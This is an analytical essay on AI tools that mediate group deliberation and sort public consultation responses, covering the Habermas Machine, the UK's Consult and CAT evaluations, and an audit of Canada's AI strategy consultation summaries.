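How much this matters depends on how the winning statement is used. Revel and Pénigaud welcome such tools as a way for a public to learn about itself, but warn against using them for binding decisions. The designers also describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject. A few bad predictions are tolerable if a council treats the statement as one piece of advice, but if it adopts the statement as policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter model has determined what was up for discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a successor in which AI agents also write and submit opinions on their users' behalf.

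### Pressure to agree

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine makes agreement a required outcome of deliberation. Every round ends with a group statement, so a group can't finish by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He adds that Habermas never promised agreement and has even called consensus "unattainable". In his reading of Habermas, people have to be open to agreeing but don't have to agree. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises similar doubts about what kind of agreement a machine can generate.

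Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of where they have agreed to disagree. The machine can write such a statement, but the statement still has to win the predicted election, where the only criterion is how much each member would agree with it. The machine therefore reports a split when it predicts that members will favour a statement describing one.

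One might also suspect that the machine wins agreement by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this idea on two sets of public discussions, one of them from the Habermas Machine. They measured how much readers disagree about what a statement would mean in practice. GPT-5 invented borderline cases, and simulated readers with different backgrounds judged whether the statement allowed each one. If a share *x* of their verdicts is yes, the ambiguity for that case is:

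4*x*(1 − *x*)

This value is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict, 0.36 when they split 90 to 10, and 1 when they split evenly. A statement's score is the average of this value over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues expected vaguer statements to attract broader support but found that they did not. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The readers were language models, and the researchers have checked the method against human readers in only one subject area, where the scores matched fairly well. Still, this is the best evidence so far on whether vagueness broadens support.

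In surveys that the designers cite, members almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. But the charity groups showed that people can feel free to choose while a facilitator shifts the result. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Cohen and Kugelberg argue in a letter that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Members knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Researchers could test how much this knowledge contributes to trust by telling some groups that a machine wrote a statement and others that a person wrote the same one.

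### No exchange between members

Palomo Hernández also objects that members take part alone, so they can't defend a view to each other or ask what somebody meant. He counts four moments when they contribute, two for writing and two for evaluating, and omits only the final choice. In his view, the design takes preferences as given and reduces deliberation to satisfying them, although people deliberate partly to work out what they ought to want.

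Members did change their minds, so the last point is too strong. In 30% of rounds, they reported that their view had moved closer to the group's. But only their own thinking and the machine's text could have changed their views. A critique in Communications of the ACM notes that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another. Those could matter more than the wording of a statement to a parish council whose members will meet again next month.

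Tessler and colleagues concede that participants lose the chance to build relationships when mediation is private. But nobody can dominate the discussion, and nobody has to voice an unpopular opinion in front of the others.

Research on workplace hierarchies suggests that a private channel has drawbacks. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in Korea, in groups of three seniors and one junior who disagreed with them. In some groups, an AI reworded the junior's private messages and posted them alongside its own arguments, so that nobody could tell whose they were. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages as machine-written, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views. In interviews for *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support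 in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, juniors also said they felt less ownership of a point once the AI had reworded it. The Habermas Machine avoids some of these problems because it rewords everybody's views and its groups had no seniors.

Private mediation could also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If these sceptics stay away, the remaining members will agree more easily and rate the machine more highly.

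### Do critiques protect disagreement?

The critiques are the members' main chance to correct the machine, and it does use them. In the three main experiments, members preferred the winning revised statement to the initial winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements, some of which the machine had produced without using the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used them.

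Critiques also seem to help the minority. The researchers used software that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the initial statements to 0.36 in the revised ones. By comparison, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that ordinary AI summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions, whichever model wrote them.

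On a scale where the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the extra weight moves the statement from 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 initially to 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 after revision, which is closer to the minority but still clearly on the majority's side. The method is rough, since the text positions explain only 41% of the variation in how members rated their own stance. It also doesn't show whether a particular reason survived. A member who opposes votes at 16 because parents could pressure young voters could find the revised statement more balanced but no longer see that reason in it.

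Members moved towards the majority view even as the group statement moved towards the minority's. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%. Critiques may have slowed this drift, sped it up by making the statement easier for dissenters to accept, or had no effect. The critique experiment doesn't show which, because everyone in it wrote a critique and the comparison was between statements. Testing this would require running groups with and without the critique step and counting how many dissenters keep their position.

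In *Consensus or Diversity?* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues studied a different way of protecting disagreement. Sixteen master's students, in four groups, discussed two Dutch climate policies in a text chat, with DeepSeek-V4 posting a message every three minutes. In one session, it summarised common ground and remaining disagreements and suggested a compromise. In the other, it compared the chat with profiles built from a survey of over 12,000 people in the Netherlands, picked a type of person whose view was missing, and argued for that view with evidence.

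With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the AI that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate. The students found this version better at bringing in new arguments and the consensus-seeking one better at finding common ground.

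Four groups are far too few to support firm conclusions. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, did not test the shifts in opinion for statistical significance, and had no groups without AI. Their consensus-seeking AI had no critique round, no predicted election and no vote, so its results are not evidence that critiques fail.

The study does point to a limit on what critiques can do, though, because they come only from people in the group. If all five members lean the same way, the machine will write a statement they like, they will suggest improvements, and the objection that a sixth person would have raised never comes up. Recruiting a mixed group solves this, and Tessler and colleagues say that any real use should include careful selection of participants. Using AI to add the missing view is cheaper, but then the AI decides which absent person's view to include, which is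 content help.

### A right to challenge the wording

The machine may or may not act on a member's critique, and the member can't see which sentence, if any, the critique changed. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that a group statement lacks legitimacy if participants can't contest how it represents them, and proposes a design that would let them.

In this design, software links each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. It also tests each link by removing a contribution, regenerating the clause and checking whether it changes, because similar wording doesn't prove influence. Members can ask what their contribution affected or why a clause is there. Each can challenge up to three clauses per round as misrepresentations, and members of under-represented groups get more challenges. Every draft must include a line naming unresolved value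 conflicts, which answers part of Palomo Hernández's objection.

Nobody has yet tested the design with a group. Tracing is likely to be its weakest part, since a sentence that blends five opinions may not change when any one of them is removed. Zaghouani would have the software report a confidence level for each link, but a member can reasonably want a more certain answer.

The last part of the design, in which people must ratify the final statement and can veto it, is the easiest to adopt. In the UK experiments, members could only choose between the initial winning statement and the revised one. In a third of rounds, they said afterwards that their own original opinion still expressed their view better than the group's final statement. A "neither" option would have let them say so in the vote.

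## The UK government's Consult tool: AI sorts responses and officials check

Members of a Habermas Machine group see the statement the machine writes for them, but people who respond to a government consultation usually see nothing until the government publishes its response, often along with its decision. If software misreads what they wrote, only an official can catch the mistake.

UK departments run 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read a sample, list the themes, and then record which themes appear in each response. This takes months and can cost £100,000. Consult does the sorting in hours. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developed Consult using ThemeFinder, its open-source package for finding and applying themes with a language model.

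### Two stages, with a check after each

Consult first generates themes and then maps each answer to them. In May 2025 DSIT published a record of the tool's steps and named the model as GPT-4o. Officials' work fits around those steps like this:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Add background to the consultation question | Tool |
| Label each answer as for or against the proposal | Tool |
| List the themes in each batch of answers | Tool |
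| Merge similar themes into a shorter list | Tool |
| Reword the themes so that they don't take sides | Tool |
| Edit the themes and sign them off | Officials |
| Map each answer to the themes it mentions | Tool |
| Check the mapping and correct it | Officials |
| Interpret the counts and write the report | Officials |

In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling". These themes name a subject but not a position, so responses from both supporters and opponents of a ban could count towards "freedom of choice". An official has to read the count together with the for-or-against labels to learn what people want.

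The sign-off on themes matters more than the later check because the tool can only assign answers to themes on the approved list. If the list has "better buses" but nothing about fares, the tool will put a complaint about fares under "better buses" or under no theme.

### The Scottish trial

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report how the tool performed in *Consult Evaluation*. They work for the Incubator for AI, the team that built Consult.

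Four officials worked on the themes using a short list, a longer list from before the tool's final merge, and example answers for each theme (three at first, ten after they asked for more). They split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each, because they knew what the later decisions would need. An engineer made the edits, and the rounds of editing continued until everyone agreed. The officials found this exhausting, partly because they couldn't change the themes afterwards and felt the list had to be perfect. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not scale.

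Six officials then checked every answer. Each answer appeared on screen with the tool's themes already ticked, and the official could add or remove ticks before saving.

The evaluation summarises agreement with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. Suppose the tool finds themes A and B in an answer, and the reviewer settles on A, B and C. Both of the tool's labels are right, so precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so recall is 2/3. Then:

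F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) / (5/3) = 0.8

Consult scored an average of 0.76 across all the answers. Reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of answers, and the median check took 23 seconds. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so by their judgement the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

Makinson and colleagues care more about the ranking of themes than the exact counts, because policymakers mostly want to know which points came up most. Reviewers' changes moved themes by about one place or less on average, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. The changes also altered which theme came first on the question the evaluation uses as its example. The tool put theme A first with 318 answers and theme B second with 277. Reviewers removed A from 84 answers and added it to 16, leaving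 it with 250, while B rose to 329. The evaluation describes the top three as unchanged, but although the same three themes stayed on top, A and B swapped places.

### Answers that fitted no theme

The tool and the reviewers could both label an answer "Other" if its reason was not on the list. The tool did this 47 times and the reviewers did it 793 times.

In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", roughly 240 answers, they were replacing the tool's label "No reason given". Not all of these were errors by the tool. Reviewers also used "Other" for answers that simply expressed disagreement, which had no label of its own, and sometimes because they had overlooked a theme on the list.

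Most of the missing themes had been on the tool's longer list. Looking back, the officials felt they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed them less. But the tool itself had produced the short list by merging themes, so keeping more of the long list would also have helped. The Incubator for AI later had policy teams start from the long list.

Reading 793 answers at the median pace takes about five hours, which is little work for a national consultation. But the officials found those answers only by checking every answer in the consultation. If they had relied on the tool to flag answers that did not fit, they would have had 47 to read.

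### Checking labels that are already there

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. A reviewer who starts from the tool's labels may accept a plausible one that they wouldn't have chosen from a blank form. The 60% of answers that Scottish reviewers left unchanged therefore include some with correct labels and perhaps some with labels that didn't seem worth changing. The evaluation can't show how many there were of each, because nobody coded the same answers without seeing the tool's labels.

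The best evidence on this comes from the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a different tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute using Google's Gemini models. CAT's F1 score for mapping was 0.75 when measured against labels from people who coded the answers blind, and 0.93 when measured against labels that researchers produced by editing CAT's own.

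Anchoring may not explain all of that gap, because the two tests used different questions and different people. Paid crowdworkers coded eight of the 11 blind questions. CAT averaged 0.82 on the three that the department's own researchers coded, and counting only those three narrows the gap from 0.18 to 0.11.

For two questions, the department also measured how well two researchers agreed with each other. It used Cohen's kappa, a score that allows for agreement by chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. On the question coded blind, agreement was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between the tool and a researcher. On a question from a live pilot, where the check started from the tool's labels, agreement was 0.75 between researchers and 0.92 between the tool and a researcher. Anchoring on those labels would produce this pattern. But each comparison rests on one question and 50 answers,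 and the researchers in the blind test had drawn up their list of themes together, which probably helped them agree.

The crowdworkers' results are more favourable to the tool. On all eight of their questions, CAT agreed with individual workers slightly more than the workers agreed with each other. So even without anchoring, CAT seems about as consistent as a paid crowdworker. It is less clear whether it is as good as an official who knows the policy.

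In an early test of Consult described in DSIT's record, two policy advisers each labelled 600 answers from an old consultation, and a senior adviser supplied the reference labels. The tool matched the senior adviser's themes exactly 62% of the time, compared with 70% and 73% for the two advisers. It took three minutes, while the advisers took six hours and made slips, such as skipping an answer, in about 2.5% of cases.

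### Is the tool closer to people than people are to each other?

Officials reading the same answer often choose different themes, so no one can reach an F1 score of 1. It is fairer to compare Consult's score with how well two people agree. The Scottish evaluation had only one reviewer per answer, so Makinson and colleagues used an agreement score of 0.81 from an earlier evaluation, slightly above Consult's 0.76. Later evaluations had two people review the same answers.

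| Evaluation | Reviewers saw the tool's labels first | F1, tool and reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures in Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier consultation) |
| Consult, water sector | Not stated | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 | – |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | – |

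The water figures come from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. Two groups of experts reviewed a sample, and Consult's results were compared with each group's. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* also reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

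That comparison gives the tool two chances to match and each group only one. A fairer figure would be the tool's average match with a single group, which can be estimated if "agreed" means identical labels. Whenever the tool matches both groups, the groups also match each other, so the tool can match both at most 55% of the time. Its average match with a single group is then at most (83 + 55) / 2 = 69%. The tool may still beat 55%, but by at most 14 percentage points rather than 28.

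The largest check was in the consultation on health and disability benefit reforms, where 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged 73% of the time, and the median check took 19 seconds. The evaluation concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process because its labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than those were to each other.

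The design makes that result likely even for a mediocre tool. Suppose two officials start from the tool's ticks, and each changes a quarter of the answers at random. The tool matches each official on 75% of answers. The officials match each other on about 56% (0.75 × 0.75), plus the few where they happened to make the same change. Random edits to a shared starting point are therefore enough to make the tool agree with the officials more than they agree with each other.

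The comparison would still reveal a really bad tool, because both officials would correct its obvious errors in the same way, and their answers would end up closer to each other's than to the tool's. But it can't show how the tool compares with someone who starts from a blank form.

A second problem with the benefits evaluation is that it compared scores from different phases. The score between two reviewers came from a first phase and the tool's score from a later one, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. Scores can change a lot between phases. On answers from an online campaign, the tool scored only 0.42 and 0.46 against the two reviewers in the first phase, but 0.86 against a single reviewer in the second. A better list of themes or less demanding reviewers could explain the increase. The Incubator for AI found the campaign results encouraging. It cited a separate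 check to support the decision to use Consult on the full consultation. That check covered 3,400 answers after the consultation closed, and the tool scored 0.85 against a single reviewer.

### When nobody reads everything

Scottish officials checked every answer because this was Consult's first live use. They told the evaluators that they would rather not check them all in future, but worried about trusting the results with no human checks. In May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that major consultations would soon use Consult "without officials manually reviewing every response individually". Officials would always review the themes and use a dashboard to search the responses and see how the tool had sorted them.

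In the water review, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the pace of the Scottish check, they could have checked about 3,400 answers in that time, but the review received over 50,000 responses, most of them through campaign surveys.

The Independent Water Commission (2025) had policy experts individually analyse the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent in their own format. The tool processed answers to the standard questionnaire, including those from two large campaign surveys where the questions matched. This division is reasonable because a technical submission is hard to sort into categories. It also means that members of the public who filled in the questionnaire could not count on a person reading their answers, unlike organisations with the staff to write a long submission.

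The published summary often reports only the most common themes. For example, 361 respondents answered "other" when asked what they most wanted from the water system, and explained their answer. The summary lists five themes in these explanations, ranging from nationalisation (19%) to regulation and accountability (9%). Readers can see that about 70 people mentioned nationalisation but not what they said about it, and a point made by only ten people would not appear.

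The government credits Consult with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Whether the tool changed any recommendation is unknown. Testing this would require comparing the recommendations of a team working from Consult's themes with those of a team working from hand-coded ones.

The Department for Transport also leaves the mapping check optional for CAT and focuses officials' time on reviewing the themes. The blind test supports this priority, because CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, so a quarter would have been missing without human review. Officials read a random sample of responses to catch such gaps. In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each raised by at least 5% of respondents. A sample of 120 gives about a 95% chance of seeing every theme at least once.

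The sample protects common views much better than rare ones. A point that 250 people make will almost certainly appear among the 120 responses, but the sample has a 30% chance of missing a point that 50 people make and a 78% chance of missing one that only ten make.

CAT lists "golden insights", which are points that only a few people make but that could matter a lot for policy. In live pilots, it had proposed 90% of the golden insights on the officials' final lists. But the officials worked from the tool's list and a small sample of responses, so they had little chance of finding a rare point that it had missed.

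Benefits officials checked far more answers, but the evaluation excluded themes below 5% when it compared rankings. This avoids exaggerating trivial changes among rare themes, but it also means the reassuring result about rankings doesn't cover minority views.

By September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* listed Consult as closed to new consultations and in testing on a small number of live ones, with wider use planned for 2027. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, had reported in April that the Department for Transport had already rolled out another tool, CAT, to cut processing from months to hours.

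### What the law asks of the decision-maker

English courts judge consultations by the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. A public body must:

- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently
- allow enough time for people to consider the proposals and respond
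- conscientiously take the responses into account before it finalises the decision.

Consult mainly affects the duty of conscientious consideration. This duty falls on the decision-maker, so software can't perform it. But with or without AI, ministers don't read 50,000 responses themselves; they rely on officials' summaries. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2005 that they may do this, provided the summary tells them everything they are legally bound to consider. The main question is whether a table of theme counts is a good enough summary.

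Sorting responses by theme and counting them probably isn't enough on its own for conscientious consideration, which is about reasons, because a single response can contain the reason that matters. A consultation is also not a vote, and the people who respond are not a representative sample. For this reason, the Department for Transport tells analysts in its guidance to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. It also accepts that a common theme doesn't necessarily deserve more weight than a rare one.

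Suppose a nurse points out that a draft rule on cosmetic injections would accidentally ban a treatment for burn scars. The tool correctly files this response under "medical exemptions", along with 11 others. Its F1 score for the response is 1, but a minister who sees "medical exemptions: 12" won't learn that the rule would ban the treatment. If the rule later went to court, a judge would probably care whether anyone had noticed the nurse's point and passed it on.

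The case for Consult is much stronger when officials use more than the counts. They can open the responses behind each theme, read the unusual ones, and include respondents' reasons in their advice. Some large manual exercises analyse only a sample, so a tool that processes every response could bring more of them to an official's attention. The time saved also helps if officials spend it reading arguments. Scottish officials reported having more time to work out what the responses meant for policy.

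Someone reading responses manually to count themes also comes across the nurse's point by chance. If officials stop reading everything, they need another way to find it, and the tool's 47 uses of "Other" suggest that its own flags aren't enough. Written summaries may also omit dissent, a risk that came up in Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. In its record, DSIT acknowledged "legal and process-based concerns" about ensuring that all responses are properly read and considered, and said that the team was working through them with lawyers.

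### Choosing the method is also a decision

Someone chooses how the AI will look for themes before any official signs off a theme. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study of that choice by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at the University of Cambridge, who applied four methods to the same 63 United Nations documents about AI.

| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest analysis, including assumptions that the texts left unstated |
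| A statistical model that groups words appearing together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations |
| A custom version of GPT-4 following a written protocol, with analysts developing the themes | 713 labels with quotations, grouped into 12 themes |
| A script sending each document to a GPT model | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later merged into nine |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but they differed in speed, depth and control. No technical test could show which was best, because the right balance depends on what the institution needs and who will answer for the result. Turobov and Coyle recommend the assisted method as a default. They also want an accountable official in each department to approve the method openly, so that the choice isn't left to whoever buys the software.

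The documents were long official texts, and the researchers used a model from 2024, so the numbers may not apply to short public comments or to current models. The finding about merging should apply more widely, because someone had to write the criteria for merging 57 themes into nine. As Leam puts it, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist." A better model might follow the criteria more faithfully, but a person would still have to choose them.

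Consult is closest to the scripted method. Its engineers wrote the instructions for merging and rewording themes, and those instructions shape the list before officials see it. The code is public, so a department could run the merging step twice with different criteria and give officials both lists. Officials could then see which themes appear on only one list and decide whether to keep them. A second list would be cheap, since running the tool on the water responses cost only £240.

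## Canada's AI strategy consultation: which views the summaries left out

Canada published both the answers to its AI strategy consultation and its summaries of them, so outsiders can compare the two. A researcher who compared them in April 2026 concluded that the summaries left out the views of many people who distrust AI or the bodies that oversee it.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, ran the consultation in October 2025. It asked 26 questions about eight policy areas, and 11,383 people sent in over 64,600 responses.

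ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that four language models (Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash) helped sort the responses into themes, much as Consult does in the UK. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and aimed to have at least 90% of responses in the right category. The department then wrote its report using the software's output, some of which was "paraphrased or taken directly".

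ISED published the report on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The government released the strategy on 4 June, according to *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026). ISED does not describe showing respondents a draft, so only people inside the process could correct the summaries. It is unclear whether different summaries would have led to a different strategy.

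The 90% target applies to sorting, so a response can be put in the right category and still be left out of the report, as the nurse's point about burn scars was. The report also gives no figures for how many people held each view, so a reader can't tell whether one in twenty respondents raised harms or one in three. The news site BetaKit tried to estimate this by counting keywords. Its *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. Keyword counts are a crude measure, since someone who thinks privacy law works well also uses the word "privacy".

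### Scoring a summary against the responses

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) audited the summaries for two of the eight areas, education and public trust. Each summary is six sentences long. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text and removed those that were in French, very short, duplicated or off topic. That left 2,496 people on education and 2,757 on trust.

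The audit relies on an embedding model, software that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A person's coverage score is the similarity between their response and the closest sentence of the summary:

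*c*(*i*) = max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the list for person *i* and *s*<sub>*j*</sub> the list for sentence *j*. Suppose a summary has one sentence about audits and one about public education, and three people respond (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Similarity to the audit sentence | Similarity to the education sentence | Coverage score |
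|---|---|---|---|
| "Make companies publish independent audits" | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| "Teach people at the library how AI works" | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "I trust neither the companies nor the regulators" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Mahajan counts a person as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. In the example the average is 0.58 and the standard deviation 0.13, so the cut-off is 0.45 and the third person is excluded.

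The score measures how closely a comment resembles the summary, so it can misjudge whether the summary represents that comment. In Mahajan's example, someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The score is only moderate, although the summary arguably represents the comment. A summary could also score well against a comment it contradicts, because "Keep AI out of schools" and "put AI in every school" share a subject and key words. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that a view is missing.

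### Six random people as a benchmark

A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, so Mahajan created a benchmark by picking six respondents at random, treating their responses as the summary, and scoring everyone again. Repeating this 2,000 times gave an average score for random summaries.

| | Education | Public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
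| Difference | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Standard deviation of the random draws | 0.024 | 0.022 |

Both official summaries did worse than the average random draw. Mahajan reports that luck would produce results this poor less than once in a thousand times. The standard deviations in the table suggest weaker evidence. Each summary is about 2.1 standard deviations below the average draw, and on a bell curve roughly one random draw in 55 would do that badly, so the result is still probably not luck.

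The result is less clear on a second measure, the Wasserstein distance. If the responses and the summary sentences are plotted as two clouds of points, this is how far one cloud would have to move to match the other. On trust, the official summary's distance was 0.684, well within the range of ordinary random draws, which averaged 0.665 with a standard deviation of 0.024.

The benchmark itself also favours the random responses. All six were written by members of the public, so their style is closer to that of the other responses, and embedding models pick up style as well as content. Each random text also joins a person's answers to as many as three questions, while a summary sentence usually makes one or two points. A joined text about audits, rules and libraries will resemble other joined texts on the same three questions. Random responses could therefore score higher than even a summary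 that included every view.

Mahajan's methods section describes rewriting the official summary to remove differences in style, but the main text doesn't report how the rewritten version scored. Rewriting the six random responses as government prose before scoring them would also help control for style. Until someone reports one of these results, the 9.1% and 8.0% are weak evidence that the summaries lost more than a short summary has to lose.

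### Who fell below the cut-off

By Mahajan's cut-off, the education summary excluded 16.9% of people and the trust summary 15.3%. These totals are almost useless for judging the summaries, because about 16% of values in any bell-shaped distribution are more than one standard deviation below the average. If a much better summary raised every score by 0.1, the cut-off would also rise by 0.1 and the same people would count as excluded.

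Who they are is more informative. Mahajan used software to group similar responses into nine clusters for education and seven for trust, and had GPT-4o-mini name most of them after reading ten typical responses from each. These are the clusters with the highest and lowest exclusion rates, along with one that breaks the pattern:

| Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Education** | | |
| Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
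| Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| **Public trust** | | |
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
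| Building public trust | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among dissenters, who were excluded at up to 90 times the rate of people closer to mainstream policy. That figure compares the extremes, so pooling all the clusters whose names express scepticism, opposition, critique, distrust or rejection gives a steadier estimate. On education, about 34% of the people in these clusters were excluded, compared with 8% of everyone else. On trust, the figures were roughly 30% and 8%. By this estimate, dissenters were about four times as likely as others to be excluded.

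The exceptions show that disagreement isn't the only cause. Half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation fell below the cut-off, although the trust summary is mostly about those topics. Almost all the people sceptical of AI in education scored well, although the education summary reports calls for AI education at every stage of schooling. The summary may resemble their words without representing their position.

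Short answers explain little of the pattern. After adjusting for other features of the text, Mahajan estimates that being in the shortest fifth lowered a person's score by about 0.04, while the most distrustful cluster averaged 0.22 below the average for trust as a whole. The choice of embedding model doesn't explain it either, since two other models put the same clusters at a disadvantage, although their results for individuals often differed.

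People excluded on one topic were also more likely to be excluded on the other. Of the 2,392 who answered on both topics, 154 fell below both cut-offs, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that summaries miss some people because of how they write. It could equally be that people who distrust AI in one answer distrust it in the next.

### What the trust summary did with scepticism

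The trust summary does mention scepticism, in two of its six sentences. The last sentence states that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI, demanding strict regulation", and an earlier one lists worries such as bias and job losses. That is roughly proportionate, since dissenting clusters contain about a third of the respondents on trust.

The summary seems to leave out a particular kind of sceptic. Respondents in the cluster with 88.1% exclusion questioned whether anyone can hold technology companies to account, and they distrusted the structures meant to do it. The summary describes sceptics as wanting strict regulation. None of its six sentences includes the view that regulation won't work, which is arguably the view that a government planning to regulate most needs to hear.

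The education summary gives one sentence to the concerns of a similar share of dissenters. It also reports that respondents emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training". According to Mahajan's analysis, the respondents whose answers most closely matched that sentence wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace AI training altogether. The difference would matter to anyone setting a curriculum, but GPT-4o-mini made the comparison, so it is worth checking by hand.

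ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* condenses the trust summary further, to three bullet points. These keep the list of risks and the call for oversight but drop the sentence on scepticism.

Mahajan overstates what the overlap between the summaries and the responses shows. About 80% of the key phrases in the summaries came from respondents, but only 13% to 18% of respondents' key phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan calls this "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any short summary that sticks to what people said will take most of its key phrases from the responses and leave out most of theirs. Each summary had 30 key phrases, while the responses had over 2,200.

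### Officials or AI

Even if the summaries did leave out these views, the audit can't show that AI was the cause. People reviewed the models' work and wrote the report, and nobody scored a summary written without AI for comparison. A department that wants a strategy to succeed also has reasons to tone down the objections.

Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, suspects that officials were responsible for the omissions. The government had also used the same method to summarise 32 reports by its expert task force. Geist, a law professor, argues that the experts disagreed about how soon and how broadly to regulate AI, but that the summary presents trust as a settled goal and turns frank complaints about slow government decisions into "government-speak". However, Geist relied on summaries from ChatGPT and Perplexity, so the comparison is between AI summaries. If anything, it suggests that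 AI can report disagreement when someone asks for it, as Geist did.

ISED could settle much of this by publishing the models' raw output alongside the final text. If responses expressing distrust appear in the raw output but not in the final text, officials removed them.

### The same question without officials

The best evidence on what models do by themselves comes from DeliberationBank, the dataset from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised samples of these opinions, and no official edited the summaries.

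Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries. Each first wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated a summary on four qualities:

- representativeness, or how well it captured that person's opinion
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or how suitable it seemed as a basis for decisions.

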